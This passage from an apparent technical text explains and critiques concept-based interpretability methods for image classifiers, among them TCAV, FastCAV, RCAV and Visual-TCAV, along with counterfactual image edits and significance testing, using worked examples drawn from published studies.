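Suppose the concept images average (0.8, 1.0) and an equal number of negatives average (0.2, 0.2). PatternCAV gives (0.6, 0.8). The mean of all the images is (0.5, 0.6), so FastCAV gives (0.3, 0.4), which is also (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Schnoor and colleagues proved that the two vectors always point in the same direction.

Pahde and colleagues tested their method, PatternCAV, on networks where they knew a concept's true direction. They added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions and brightened some X-rays of children's hands to make pairs of images with and without each concept. The difference in activations within a pair gives the true direction. At all 13 of the VGG16 layers they checked, PatternCAV found a direction closer to the true one than a support vector machine did, although the support vector machine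 was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

They also drew ten classes of cartoon birds, each defined by a single part such as the wings or the beak, and chose the other parts at random. A network has to use the defining part to identify the class, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with PatternCAV, but only in ResNet18 with the usual classifiers. This measure is generous because it counts a score of 0 as just as good as a score of 1, even though a 0 would mean that the defining part counted against the class. Still, the results across networks favour the difference of means.

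The other argument for FastCAV is speed. Schmalwasser and colleagues found it 46.4 times faster on average than a support vector machine. For ResNet-50, one CAV took 1.1 seconds instead of 135, a difference that matters when computing 500 of them. FastCAV was about as accurate (0.89 against 0.87), and its vectors varied less when the random images changed.

Switching methods doesn't seem to change the conclusions. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated a TCAV test of GoogLeNet on the class "ladybug". With both methods, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged", especially in later layers. Ladybirds have dots but no stripes, and the researchers suggest that "striped" matters because the network responds to the blades of grass in many ladybird photographs. This is plausible but untested.

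The difference of means looks like the better default for TCAV. Pahde and colleagues still recommend an ordinary classifier for deciding whether a picture contains a concept, because that task benefits from good separation between examples with and without the concept.

### Describing the concept in words

Collecting images of a concept is slow, and in medicine it requires experts. Researchers can instead describe the concept in words and get its vector from CLIP or a similar model. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map a picture and a fitting caption to nearby vectors. If the classifier being tested is built on CLIP, computing the concept vector takes one pass through the text encoder, as Teneggi and Sulam (2024) note in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*.

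Classifiers other than CLIP have their own activation spaces, so the tester needs a way to translate between those spaces and CLIP's. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) describes running the ImageNet training images through both networks and fitting a linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's. Nicolson and colleagues train a map in each direction and use the one from CLIP to the classifier to turn a phrase into a CAV. They use the other map during training to check that a vector mapped into the other network's space and back returns to where it started. This check lets them train on text too, even though an image classifier has no activations for text.

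Huang and colleagues transfer CLIP's ratings of pictures to the classifier, rather than its vectors. CLIP rates how well each picture in a large pool fits the words for a concept, and they adjust the concept activation vector (CAV) until it ranks the pictures similarly inside the classifier. They first rescale CLIP's ratings because the two networks' similarity values differ in average and spread. Janizek and colleagues use a similar method with a standard regression.

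Nicolson and colleagues tested their version on chest X-rays with a bias they had planted. They removed patients from the training data who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with a collapsed lung also had a device. They took 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports and ranked them by how strongly each raised the logit for "collapsed lung". Of the top 50 sentences, 44 were about support devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data.

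The contrast is convincing, but the 13 are hard to explain. They might reflect a real shortcut in the ordinary model, since tubes and collapsed lungs may also occur together in ordinary hospital data. They might also come from a poor translation or from noise in the gradients, and Nicolson and colleagues say it is difficult to tell which. Image concept sets have an advantage here because a tester can inspect their contents, whereas a concept defined by text depends on how CLIP encodes the words.

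### What TCAV found in two well-known networks

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks widely used at the time. They used relative CAVs to test colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

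Other results were less comfortable, with the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and a particular race relevant to "ping-pong ball". *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) had already linked ping-pong balls with race using example pictures, and TCAV quantified the link. The effect of race grew stronger towards the output, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

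For "dumbbell", 30 search results per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier work, in which researchers generated a picture to show what a network associated with dumbbells and the picture included an arm holding one.

These findings are mostly of historical interest, since both networks are out of date. They are also limited evidence of harm. Kim and colleagues computed the scores on photographs of the class itself, so the apron result means that moving the network's representation of an apron photograph towards "female" raises the apron logit. It does not show that the network detects aprons on women who are not wearing one, or that it misses aprons on men. To establish either, a tester would need to count errors for men and women separately.

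The score also doesn't measure whether the effect was large enough to change any decision. Stock and Cisse define an undesirable bias as a learned pattern that often strongly influences a model's decisions and conflicts with the values of the society in which the model operates. Because the score only counts signs, it cannot show that a pattern's influence is strong, and no measurement of a network can determine a society's values.

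Errors on ImageNet are also hard to count, because many pictures contain more than one thing. If a photograph of a cook is labelled "frying pan", the answer "apron" counts as a mistake even if the cook is wearing one. Stock and Cisse had five people judge each picture that ResNet-101 had apparently got wrong. When they counted the network's answer as right if at least four of the five accepted it as relevant to the picture, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%.

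### The caption experiment

Nobody knows for sure which cues a real network uses, so it is hard to check whether a TCAV score is right. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could work out, at least roughly, which cues the networks used. They took pictures from three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), wrote a caption on each one, and trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At 0% noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. The noisier the captions, the more a network needed the rest of the picture to classify it correctly.

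Kim et al. tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied on the picture, and if accuracy fell, that it relied on the caption. They then made one CAV from the pictures of each class and another from the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy results, which served as an approximate ground truth.

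The TCAV scores agreed closely with the networks' accuracy on images without captions. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, whatever the noise level, and the picture's TCAV score was high in each case. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the picture and others on the caption. The picture's TCAV score rose with the noise, and so did accuracy without captions.

This check is only approximate because, as with the cue-suppression experiments on shape and texture, accuracy without captions only shows whether a network can do without them. A network that used the caption whenever there was one and the picture otherwise would be classed as relying on the picture. The two concepts, captions and pictures of cabs, were also about as easy to tell apart as concepts can be, so success with them is encouraging but does not guarantee success with brown and black hair.

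For the saliency map study, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people online and showed them maps from two of the same four networks, those at 0% and 100% noise, made with two saliency methods. Each person saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task they looked at four pictures with their maps. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale, and their confidence on a five-point scale.

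People using the maps chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or favoured the wrong one. For the cab class at 0% noise, for example, they thought the caption mattered more. They were also about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method led them to the correct answer, the other did not, so a developer could not have solved the problem by picking the better method.

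The study is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps for this kind of question, but it is not a fair comparison of maps and TCAV because no participant read a TCAV score. A number labelled "caption" is easier to read than a heat map, but people can misread numbers too. For example, they might take a score of 0.8 to mean that stripes make up 80% of the reason for a decision.

### A model that departed from the doctor

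The last test in the TCAV paper used a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if untreated. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different grades. Kim and colleagues could therefore compare the model with a written human standard. They also had an eye specialist to discuss the results with.

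At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use at that grade and low for one that they do not. At grade 1, the mild form, the scores only partly matched the signs doctors use. Microaneurysms, a sign doctors use at that grade, scored high. But a category of aneurysms that the paper abbreviates as HMA also scored high, although doctors associate it with grade 2 and it was more common in the grade 2 photographs.

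Kim and colleagues connect this with a known fault of the model, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The specialist said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1. Ideally, a concept test should let an expert who knows nothing about neural networks see which cue is out of place and say what to do about it.

However, the explanation for the fault is weaker than it looks. A high score at grade 1 means that HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself would make the model more likely to call an eye mild, but the fault was that it called mild eyes moderate. HMA could still be the cause if it raised the grade 2 logit even more, but checking this requires comparing its effect on both logits in the same photograph.

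## Measuring what a concept does to a single prediction

To compare a concept's effect on two grades in the same photograph, a tester needs a measure that is reliable for a single image. TCAV's concept sensitivity may not be reliable enough, because it is a gradient and can mislead about the effect of any change large enough to matter.

Suppose a class score depends on a single activation *a*:

*g*(*a*) = *a* − *a*²

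The slope is 1 − 2*a*. At *a* = 0.2 that is +0.6, which suggests that more of the concept raises the score. A step of 0.1 raises it from 0.16 to 0.21. But the score peaks at *a* = 0.5 and then falls, so a step of 1 takes it from 0.16 to −0.24, a change of −0.40 instead of the +0.60 expected from the slope. A network could behave like this if a few stripes made a picture look more like a zebra but a great many made it look like a barcode.

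### Taking a real step

Pfau and colleagues replace the gradient with an actual step in a method they call Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). The tester runs an image through the network up to the chosen layer, moves its activations a set distance along the CAV, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The score is the change in the softmax probability of the class:

*s* = *p*(*a* + α*v*) − *p*(*a*)

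As in the formula for concept sensitivity, *a* stands for the image's activations and *v* for the CAV. α is the step length, and *p* gives the probability of the class instead of the logit that *h* gave.

The toy network scored horses partly by lettering. With a CAV that points along its lettering activation, a step of 1 raises the horse logit from 2.0 to 3.5 and the probability of "horse" from 0.67 to 0.90, so *s* is 0.23. A second, equal step raises the logit by another 1.5 but the probability by only 0.08, because the probability is already close to 1. A network that relies on a concept can therefore have a low RCAV score if its predicted probability was already high.

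For a whole class, RCAV counts signs much as TCAV does:

*S* = (share of the class's images with *s* ≥ 0) − 0.5

The result lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and Pfau and colleagues read 0 as "irrelevant". If the concept raises the probability in 80% of zebra photographs and lowers it in the rest, *S* is 0.3. Like the TCAV score, *S* does not reflect the size of each effect. It can also be high for a concept the network does not use. The toy network does not use daylight, so a step along its daylight activation gives *s* = 0 for every horse. Because the formula counts zeros as positive, *S* is 0.5, its maximum, whereas TCAV gave the same concept its minimum score. Exact zeros are rare in real networks, but this problem is a good reason to look at the image scores as well as the class score.

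The tester has to choose the step length, α, without knowing the true effect. Pfau and colleagues suggest a length that puts most image scores between 0.001 and 0.1, the range they saw in their tests. They used α = 10 throughout. Very long steps are risky because they can produce activations that no image would cause.

RCAV also has a stricter significance test than TCAV, based on shuffled labels. *Why Fake?* (2026) uses RCAV scores to identify the concepts that detectors of faked faces rely on, then adds or removes those concepts to see whether the prediction changes.

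### Two benchmarks with known answers

Checking image scores requires knowing a concept's actual effect on each prediction. Pfau and colleagues built two datasets in which every test image has two versions, an original and one with the concept changed. The difference between the model's predictions for the two versions is the true effect.

The first, Textured Fashion MNIST, starts from a standard set of small pictures of clothes and replaces the surface of each garment with a texture. In the training pictures, T-shirts always had spirals, other shirts always had zigzags, and the remaining classes had dots and stripes. For the test, the researchers blended one texture into another, for instance by making a spiral T-shirt 10% more zigzag, and recorded how the prediction changed.

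The second uses CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope slides of lymph node tissue. The researchers raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue and left the healthy tissue alone, to imitate a hospital that happens to use a different scanner for sicker patients. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is almost invisible to a person, and compared the predictions before and after.

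The main measure is the share of image pairs that a method puts in the right order. If contrast affects slide A more than slide B, the method should give A the higher score. Random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. On the tissue slides, RCAV ordered 92% correctly and TCAV 45%. On the clothes, the figures were 64% for RCAV and 53% for TCAV.

Pfau and colleagues also report rank correlations on the tissue slides of 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. These are not separate evidence from the shares of correctly ordered pairs, 92% and 45%. Without ties, this kind of correlation equals twice that share minus 1, which gives about 0.84 and −0.10.

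The comparison looks less dramatic in the appendix, which gives the tissue results for four layers of the network:

| Layer, from early to late | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

The headline figure comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. At the other three layers, TCAV did much better than guessing, though RCAV still clearly outperformed it, by 14 to 21 percentage points. These results do not support the conclusion that TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random.

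The reason RCAV outperformed TCAV is also less clear than it seems. Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its use of the gradient, which treats the output as changing in a straight line. But when they tested RCAV with different step lengths at the early layer, it still ordered 81% of pairs correctly with a step of only 0.1, which is close to a gradient. In the same experiment, it ordered 94% correctly with a step of 10 and 91% with a step of 100. Between 0.1 and 10, the average score grew in proportion to the step, as it would on a straight line. Curvature may explain the improvement from 81% to 94%, but it hardly explains the gap between 81% and TCAV's 45%.

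A more likely cause is that the benchmark defines the true effect as a change in probability, which is what RCAV measures, while TCAV uses the gradient of the logit. These two measures can rank images very differently. In a two-class model, widening the gap between the logits by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.50 by about 0.025, but raises one of 0.99 by only 0.001. Comparing RCAV with a version of TCAV that used the gradient of the probability would show how much of RCAV's advantage comes from the step itself.

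The clothing result is a reason to be cautious about relying on either method. RCAV's 64% is closer to guessing than to a perfect score, and the method worked best at two neighbouring layers and found nothing at the others. The researchers attribute this to the other layers not encoding a texture as one consistent direction. They could see the difference between layers because they knew the true effects, which a tester with an ordinary classifier does not. Both benchmarks also use small changes, so they provide little evidence of how well RCAV would predict the effect of removing a concept entirely.

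### How much a concept contributed, and where

RCAV estimates how a prediction would change if the picture had more of a concept. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much the concept already in the picture contributed to the prediction, and also shows where the network detected it.

Their method is for convolutional networks and uses the same stacks of grids as Grad-CAM. They compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per grid. To locate the concept, they combine the grids as Grad-CAM does, but with these weights in place of the gradients, so the resulting heat map highlights stripes, for example, rather than whatever supports "zebra". They use the example images to scale this map so that 0 is a typical response to pictures without the concept and 1 is a strong response to the concept.

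A technique called integrated gradients gives the amount. It averages the gradients along a straight path from all-zero activations to the image's real ones, then multiplies each activation by its average gradient. The products add up to the total change in the logit along the path. For the function *g* above, the average slope from 0 to 1.2 is −0.2, even though the slope at 0 is +1. Multiplying the average slope by 1.2 gives a contribution of −0.24, which equals the change in the score.

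De Santis and colleagues then keep the part of these contributions that belongs to the concept:

attribution = sum over positions of [map value × sum over grids of (CAV weight × contribution)]

Suppose the map is 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else, and two grids with weights of 1 and 0.5 contribute 0.3 and 0.1 there. The attribution is 1 × (1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35. The method rescales the contributions to a class so that they total at most 1, which makes 0.35 a substantial share.

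In one example, a network had mistaken an ox for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Some of the pictures had a small tag, a letter in a coloured square: "C" for cucumber, "T" for taxi and "Z" for zebra. The share of tagged training pictures ranged from none to all. The test pictures had the wrong tags, such as a "T" on a cucumber, so a network that relied on the tag would give the wrong answer. Wrong tags are a better check than removing the captions, as the TCAV paper did, because they show which cue a network follows when the tag and the object disagree.

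The attributions closely tracked the networks' mistakes. As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy on wrongly tagged zebras fell and the attribution of the "C" tag rose. TCAV gave that tag almost the same score in the networks trained with 25%, 75% and 100% tagged pictures, even though those networks differed in accuracy.

Unexpectedly, the network trained only on tagged pictures did not use the "Z". It classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, and the method correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. But with more than two classes, the method keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show that a "T" counts against "zebra", which is the kind of evidence this network relied on.

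Attributions for different concepts can overlap. "Spotted" and "black and white" could each account for 60% of a dalmatian logit, because both may draw on the same activations. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two shares, or to assume that removing the spots would cut the logit by exactly 60%.

### Changing the picture

The alternative is to change the picture and run the whole network again. A counterfactual image is a copy that differs from the original in only one concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define a concept's effect as the model's average output with the concept minus its average output without it, when everything else stays the same.

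They show why this matters with pictures of a single bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so colour would have made a good shortcut. But recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0. Since most green bars were vertical, the CAV for "green" probably pointed partly towards "vertical" as well.

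The main advantage of editing the picture is that if only the colour changes and the prediction changes too, the colour caused the change. This holds whichever direction the network uses for colour, and even if it has no such direction. The edited picture passes through every layer, whereas RCAV skips the early layers and relies on the assumption that the CAV describes what they would have done. An edited picture is also an input the model could receive, and a person can look at it and check whether the edit changed more than it should have.

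A step in activation space supports a weaker claim, that the later layers would respond in a certain way if their input moved in a certain direction. It doesn't show that any real picture would move the input that way. The same limit applies to *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025), which explains why a classifier labels a photograph private. The method subtracts a concept described in words, such as "baby", from the vector that represents the photograph, and checks whether the label changes. This avoids the computation and the flaws of image generators, but produces no edited picture to inspect.

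Recolouring a bar is easy, but turning a male doctor into a female one in the same clothes and pose requires a program that can generate realistic pictures. Goyal and colleagues used an early type of image generator and warned that it could learn the unwanted links between concepts in the data. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator together with the classifier and then changes the generator's internal settings one at a time. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found settings for eye shape and for pointed or dropped ears. However, every classifier needs its own generator, and a person has to work out what each setting means.

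In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) changed pictures by editing their captions. One model writes a caption for the picture, a language model changes one detail, such as "husky" to "schnauzer", and an image generator redraws the picture to match. On 15 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.0%. The generator sometimes changed things that the caption edit did not call for. When "woman" became "lifeguard", it also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and when "people" became "athletes", it changed their apparent race.

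With image-editing models from 2025 and 2026, such as FLUX.2, Gemini Image and Qwen-Image-Edit, the tester types the change they want. *LINE* (2026) uses an instruction to remove the concept from the image. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent decides which edits to try.

### Checking an edit

An edited image is evidence about a concept only if the editing model changed that concept and nothing else. Editing models often fail to do this. *LINE* reports that Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes left the concept in place or altered unrelated features. The model also sometimes returned an image of a different size, which may by itself have changed the network's activations.

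One way to catch such failures is to have a model answer questions about the edited picture. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), a language model writes roughly five yes-or-no questions for each edit, some about what should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited picture, and the researchers keep the edit only if every answer is right. This works for anything that can be put into a question, but it misses changes that nobody thought to ask about.

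Comparing pixels catches some of those. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) edits pictures to test models that answer questions about them. A detector and an outlining tool mark the object that the edit should affect, and a program counts the changed pixels inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. The researchers retry each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and discard the rest.

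The second threshold is loose enough to let almost a third of the background change, and a classifier that relies on backgrounds might well react to that. The method also needs an object to outline, so it doesn't work for contrast, lighting or a patient's age, which affect the whole picture.

For those, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use three standard checks:

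- Composition: ask for no change, and measure how far the result is from the original.
- Reversibility: make a change, undo it, and measure the distance again.
- Effectiveness: use separate classifiers to check that the intended property changed and the others did not.

In the third check, when their editor switched an X-ray between a front and a back view, the classifier used to check the view detected the new one in 99.6% of cases. The output of the classifier for the patient's sex matched the original label in 94.8% of cases, but the output of the one for fluid around the lungs matched in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be the classifier's own mistakes. But a tester who used these images to measure how the view affects a fluid detector could not be sure that the fluid had stayed the same.

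Xing and colleagues argue that typed instructions make this worse, because image generators trained on captions learn which things tend to appear together. Asking for an older patient may also add a pacemaker to the image. Their image editor instead takes view, sex, age and fluid as separate inputs.

Image editors can also leave traces that people do not notice but classifiers might. To check for this, one can run the editor without requesting any change and see whether the prediction still moves. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes this control for Qwen-Image-Edit and maps the differences that appear. Prabhu and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 and found that ResNet-50 was exactly as accurate on the redrawn pictures as on the originals. Individual predictions could still have changed, with gains and losses in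 accuracy cancelling out. *OCCAM* (2026) paints over an object, measures how far the class logit falls, and checks that flaws in the painting do not explain the fall.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) show in *RoentMod* what can happen without these controls. They used an editor to add one disease at a time to X-rays of healthy chests and ran four diagnostic models on the results. Each disease they added changed the models' predictions for all the others. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one model's predictions for other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models probably use one disease as a shortcut for another.

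Two radiology readers checked 800 of the edited X-rays and found 93% of them realistic. But they also saw an enlarged heart in many pictures edited to show other conditions, and a model that reports one in those pictures is right. The rate was 35% to 50% for most of these conditions. It was 92% for fluid in the lungs, which makes more sense because heart trouble usually causes it.

The finding is more convincing for conditions the editor rarely added by accident. Even for those conditions, the study compared edited X-rays with unedited ones, so traces of the editor could have raised every prediction. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited X-rays may contain changes too subtle for a reader to see. Running healthy X-rays through the editor with a request for a normal chest would have given a fairer baseline.

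### An edit test on faces

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people check the edits much more thoroughly. They wanted to know whether a classifier that detects blond hair changes its answer when only the person's sex changes. They used a text-guided editor on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to make 720 pairs, with equal numbers of men and women and of people with and without blond hair.

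Five people judged each pair against a list of features such as facial hair, jawline and Adam's apple. The researchers kept a pair only if at least three of the five called it correct, which left 230. Five other people then checked those and found that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiles had each stayed the same in an average of 96.0%.

An ordinary classifier labeled 95.5% of the original test photographs correctly but changed its answer on 10.3% of the pairs. In a second set of 144 pairs from another collection of faces, a smile classifier changed its answer on 18.1%.

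These are good reasons to suspect both classifiers, but the exact figures are uncertain. In some pairs, the hair colour itself had changed, so the classifier was right to change its answer. The editor also tended to remove makeup when it made a woman look like a man. The researchers did not reject pairs for this, because so many of the women in the photographs wore makeup. Some of the 10.3% may therefore be an effect of makeup. More than two thirds of the pairs also failed the first check, so the remaining faces may be the easiest to edit and not typical of the collection.

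Jung and colleagues then trained a classifier to give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, and it changed its answer on only 2.5% of the test pairs. It may have improved partly by learning to ignore the editor's traces, because the same editor made the training pairs. But among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between men and women in how often the classifier gave a particular answer grew from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points, so it did not become fairer in the other sense.

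They attribute this to features, such as hair length, that go with sex in the photographs but stay the same in the edit. A classifier can treat both pictures in a pair alike and still treat long-haired people, who are mostly women, differently from short-haired people, who are mostly men. When the researchers also reduced the classifier's reliance on such features, it did well on both measures. An edit from female to male should shorten the hair if the tester wants to measure the effect of everything that tends to go with being a man in these photographs. If the edit leaves the hair alone, the test covers only the face, and a classifier that relies on hair length will pass.

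## Deciding whether a score differs from chance

If a tester splits 100 random pictures into two piles by coin toss and labels one pile "the concept", they will still get a CAV and a TCAV score, and the score will rarely be exactly 0.5. A score of 0.8 for "striped" therefore means little until the tester knows how often a meaningless concept would score as high.

### Repeating the run with new random pictures

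Kim and colleagues apply a t-test to the scores from their repeated runs, which share the same concept images but have new random negatives each time. The test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

The p-value gets smaller as t gets further from zero. It is the probability of getting an average at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one if the true average were 0.5. A result is significant if its p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05. Kim and colleagues divide the threshold by two to make it stricter.

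*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a common variant with 30 runs per concept. This variant compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs made from pairs of random image sets, and requires a p-value below 0.01. The baseline is therefore measured, although in practice it is often very close to 0.5.

Both versions have the same weakness: each run uses different negatives but the same concept images, so any accident in the concept images affects every run. Suppose someone picks 50 random pictures as the "concept", and by chance they contain more grass than usual. The CAVs from all 500 runs will then point slightly towards grass. If the zebra scores average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.15, t is 0.06 / (0.15 / √500), or about 8.9, and a meaningless concept passes easily. With only 10 runs, t would be 1.3 and the same concept would fail. More runs make the problem worse because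 the t-test measures how precisely the tester knows the average for these 50 pictures, not how much the average would change with another 50.

Pfau and colleagues also object that the t-test underestimates the spread of the null distribution, which is the set of scores a test gives when there is no real concept to find. Those scores also do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. If those scores commonly range from 0.2 to 0.8, an average of 0.56 would not be unusual, however precisely it is measured.

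### Shuffling the concept labels

Their replacement is a permutation test, which builds the null distribution from the tester's own images. The tester computes the real score, then shuffles the labels of the concept set, so that "striped" now marks an arbitrary selection of the same pictures. They compute a new CAV from the shuffled labels and score the class with it. After several hundred shuffles, the p-value is a simple share:

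p = number of shuffles with |shuffled score| ≥ |real score| / number of shuffles

The score is RCAV's class score, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no effect. The vertical bars mean the sign does not matter. If "striped" scores 0.42 for zebras and 3 of 500 shuffles give a score of at least 0.42 or at most −0.42, the p-value is 3/500, or 0.006.

Testing several layers gives several chances of a false alarm. Pfau and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five layers, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.01, so a concept is significant at a given layer if no more than 5 of the 500 shuffles match its score. The program can stop at the sixth match, since the result can no longer be significant. Pfau and colleagues found that, because it stops early, their test took a quarter of TCAV's time on average.

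This p-value is slightly too small, because it can be exactly zero. The usual remedy is to count the real labelling as one of the shuffles. With 5 matches, the p-value is then 6/501, or 0.012, so at most 4 matches are allowed.

The correction also has to cover every test the tester ran. Testing twenty concepts at five layers makes 100 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, about five would give false positives even if no concept had any effect. Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0005. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, because the real labelling is counted alongside the shuffles, so the tester would need at least 1,999 shuffles. Adding layers increases both the number of tests and the shuffles needed per test, so the worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

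Pfau and colleagues advise choosing the concept set that gives the narrowest null distribution, because a real effect is then easier to detect. This is sound provided the tester chooses by looking only at the shuffled scores and not at the real one. Pfau and colleagues also keep the number of images per class equal across the concepts, so that "striped" does not mean "zebra or tiger".

The test fails on TCAV scores from a second-to-last layer where every score is 0 or 1. Every shuffle then produces a score as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 1 for every concept.

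### Negative controls

You can estimate how often a test gives false positives by running it on negative controls, which are pairs of a concept and a class that should be unrelated. Pfau and colleagues tested GoogLeNet using colours with the class "apron" and textures with "great white shark". They chose the first class in ImageNet's order that seemed unrelated, which at least kept them from picking a convenient one.

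| Share of tests that raised a false alarm | Colour and apron | Texture and shark |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, before correction | 100% | 100% |
| TCAV, after correction | 100% | 100% |
| RCAV, before correction | 5% | 13% |
| RCAV, after correction | 0% | 0% |

Pfau and colleagues tried each method's score with each significance test on the shark textures, without correction, to separate the effect of RCAV's score from the effect of its test. They also tried a third test, which compares the real CAV with random directions.

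| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The t-test is the main problem, since it gives 93% false alarms even with RCAV's score. Random directions are a poor substitute for shuffled labels, probably because real images never vary along most of them.

The 60% for TCAV's score with a permutation test is harder to explain. A permutation test should keep its false-alarm rate with any score, as long as shuffled labels fairly imitate "no effect", but they may not. Shuffling imitates a concept that the network does not encode, whereas GoogLeNet almost certainly encodes stripes and dots, whether or not it uses them to recognise sharks. A direction that the network encodes strongly might move the shark score more consistently than a direction made from shuffled labels. If so, a permutation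 test can still give a positive result for a concept that the network encodes but does not use.

Some of the alarms may also have been true. A shark photograph shows mostly smooth skin and water, so adding zigzags could well make it look less like a shark, and the test counts negative effects too. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much GoogLeNet relies on these concepts. They mention an untrained network as an alternative, since it cannot have learned to rely on anything. But CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false-alarm rate there might not carry over to trained ones.

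There were also few tests. Pfau and colleagues used four colours, three textures and five layers, which would make 20 tests for the apron and 15 for the shark. The 5% and 13% would then be one false alarm for the apron and two for the shark. Tests on layers of the same network are not independent, but even if all 35 were, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The results are strong evidence against the t-test but only weak evidence that RCAV's false-alarm rate is close to zero.

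A test that never finds anything also has a low false-alarm rate. Pfau and colleagues therefore repeated two of the original TCAV experiments. RCAV still identified many concepts as significant, though only at some layers, whereas TCAV identified everything as significant. This is reassuring, but the true answers are again unknown.

### Controls with a known training target

One way around this is to use classifiers trained to detect a known feature as controls. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect a single feature of skin lesions, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. A good test should pick out that feature. They required TCAV to give it the highest average score, significantly different from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. TCAV met this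 standard for 11 of the 16 classifiers. A test based on generated images, in which one feature increases step by step, identified the right feature for all 16.

TCAV failed on all four vision-transformer classifiers and on one ResNet-50. Its results also changed a lot when the researchers retrained the same kind of network from a different random start. The rank correlation between the two sets of concept scores averaged 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the generated images. This is partly because they ran TCAV on late layers, where it could only score 0 or 1 in two of the three network types, so the comparison is unfavourable to TCAV.

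Controls of this kind can also go wrong. For an earlier one, Rahman and colleagues used the images with the highest and lowest values for a bluish-white veil over the lesion. Very few images had a veil, so the two groups differed much more in blood vessels than in veils, and the classifier apparently learned the vessels. TCAV still passed this control because its concept images were chosen using the same misleading labels. For the 16 later controls, the researchers paired images that differed in the target feature but were similar in the other six. They point out that even with this pairing, they know what the classifier was trained to detect but not how it detects it.

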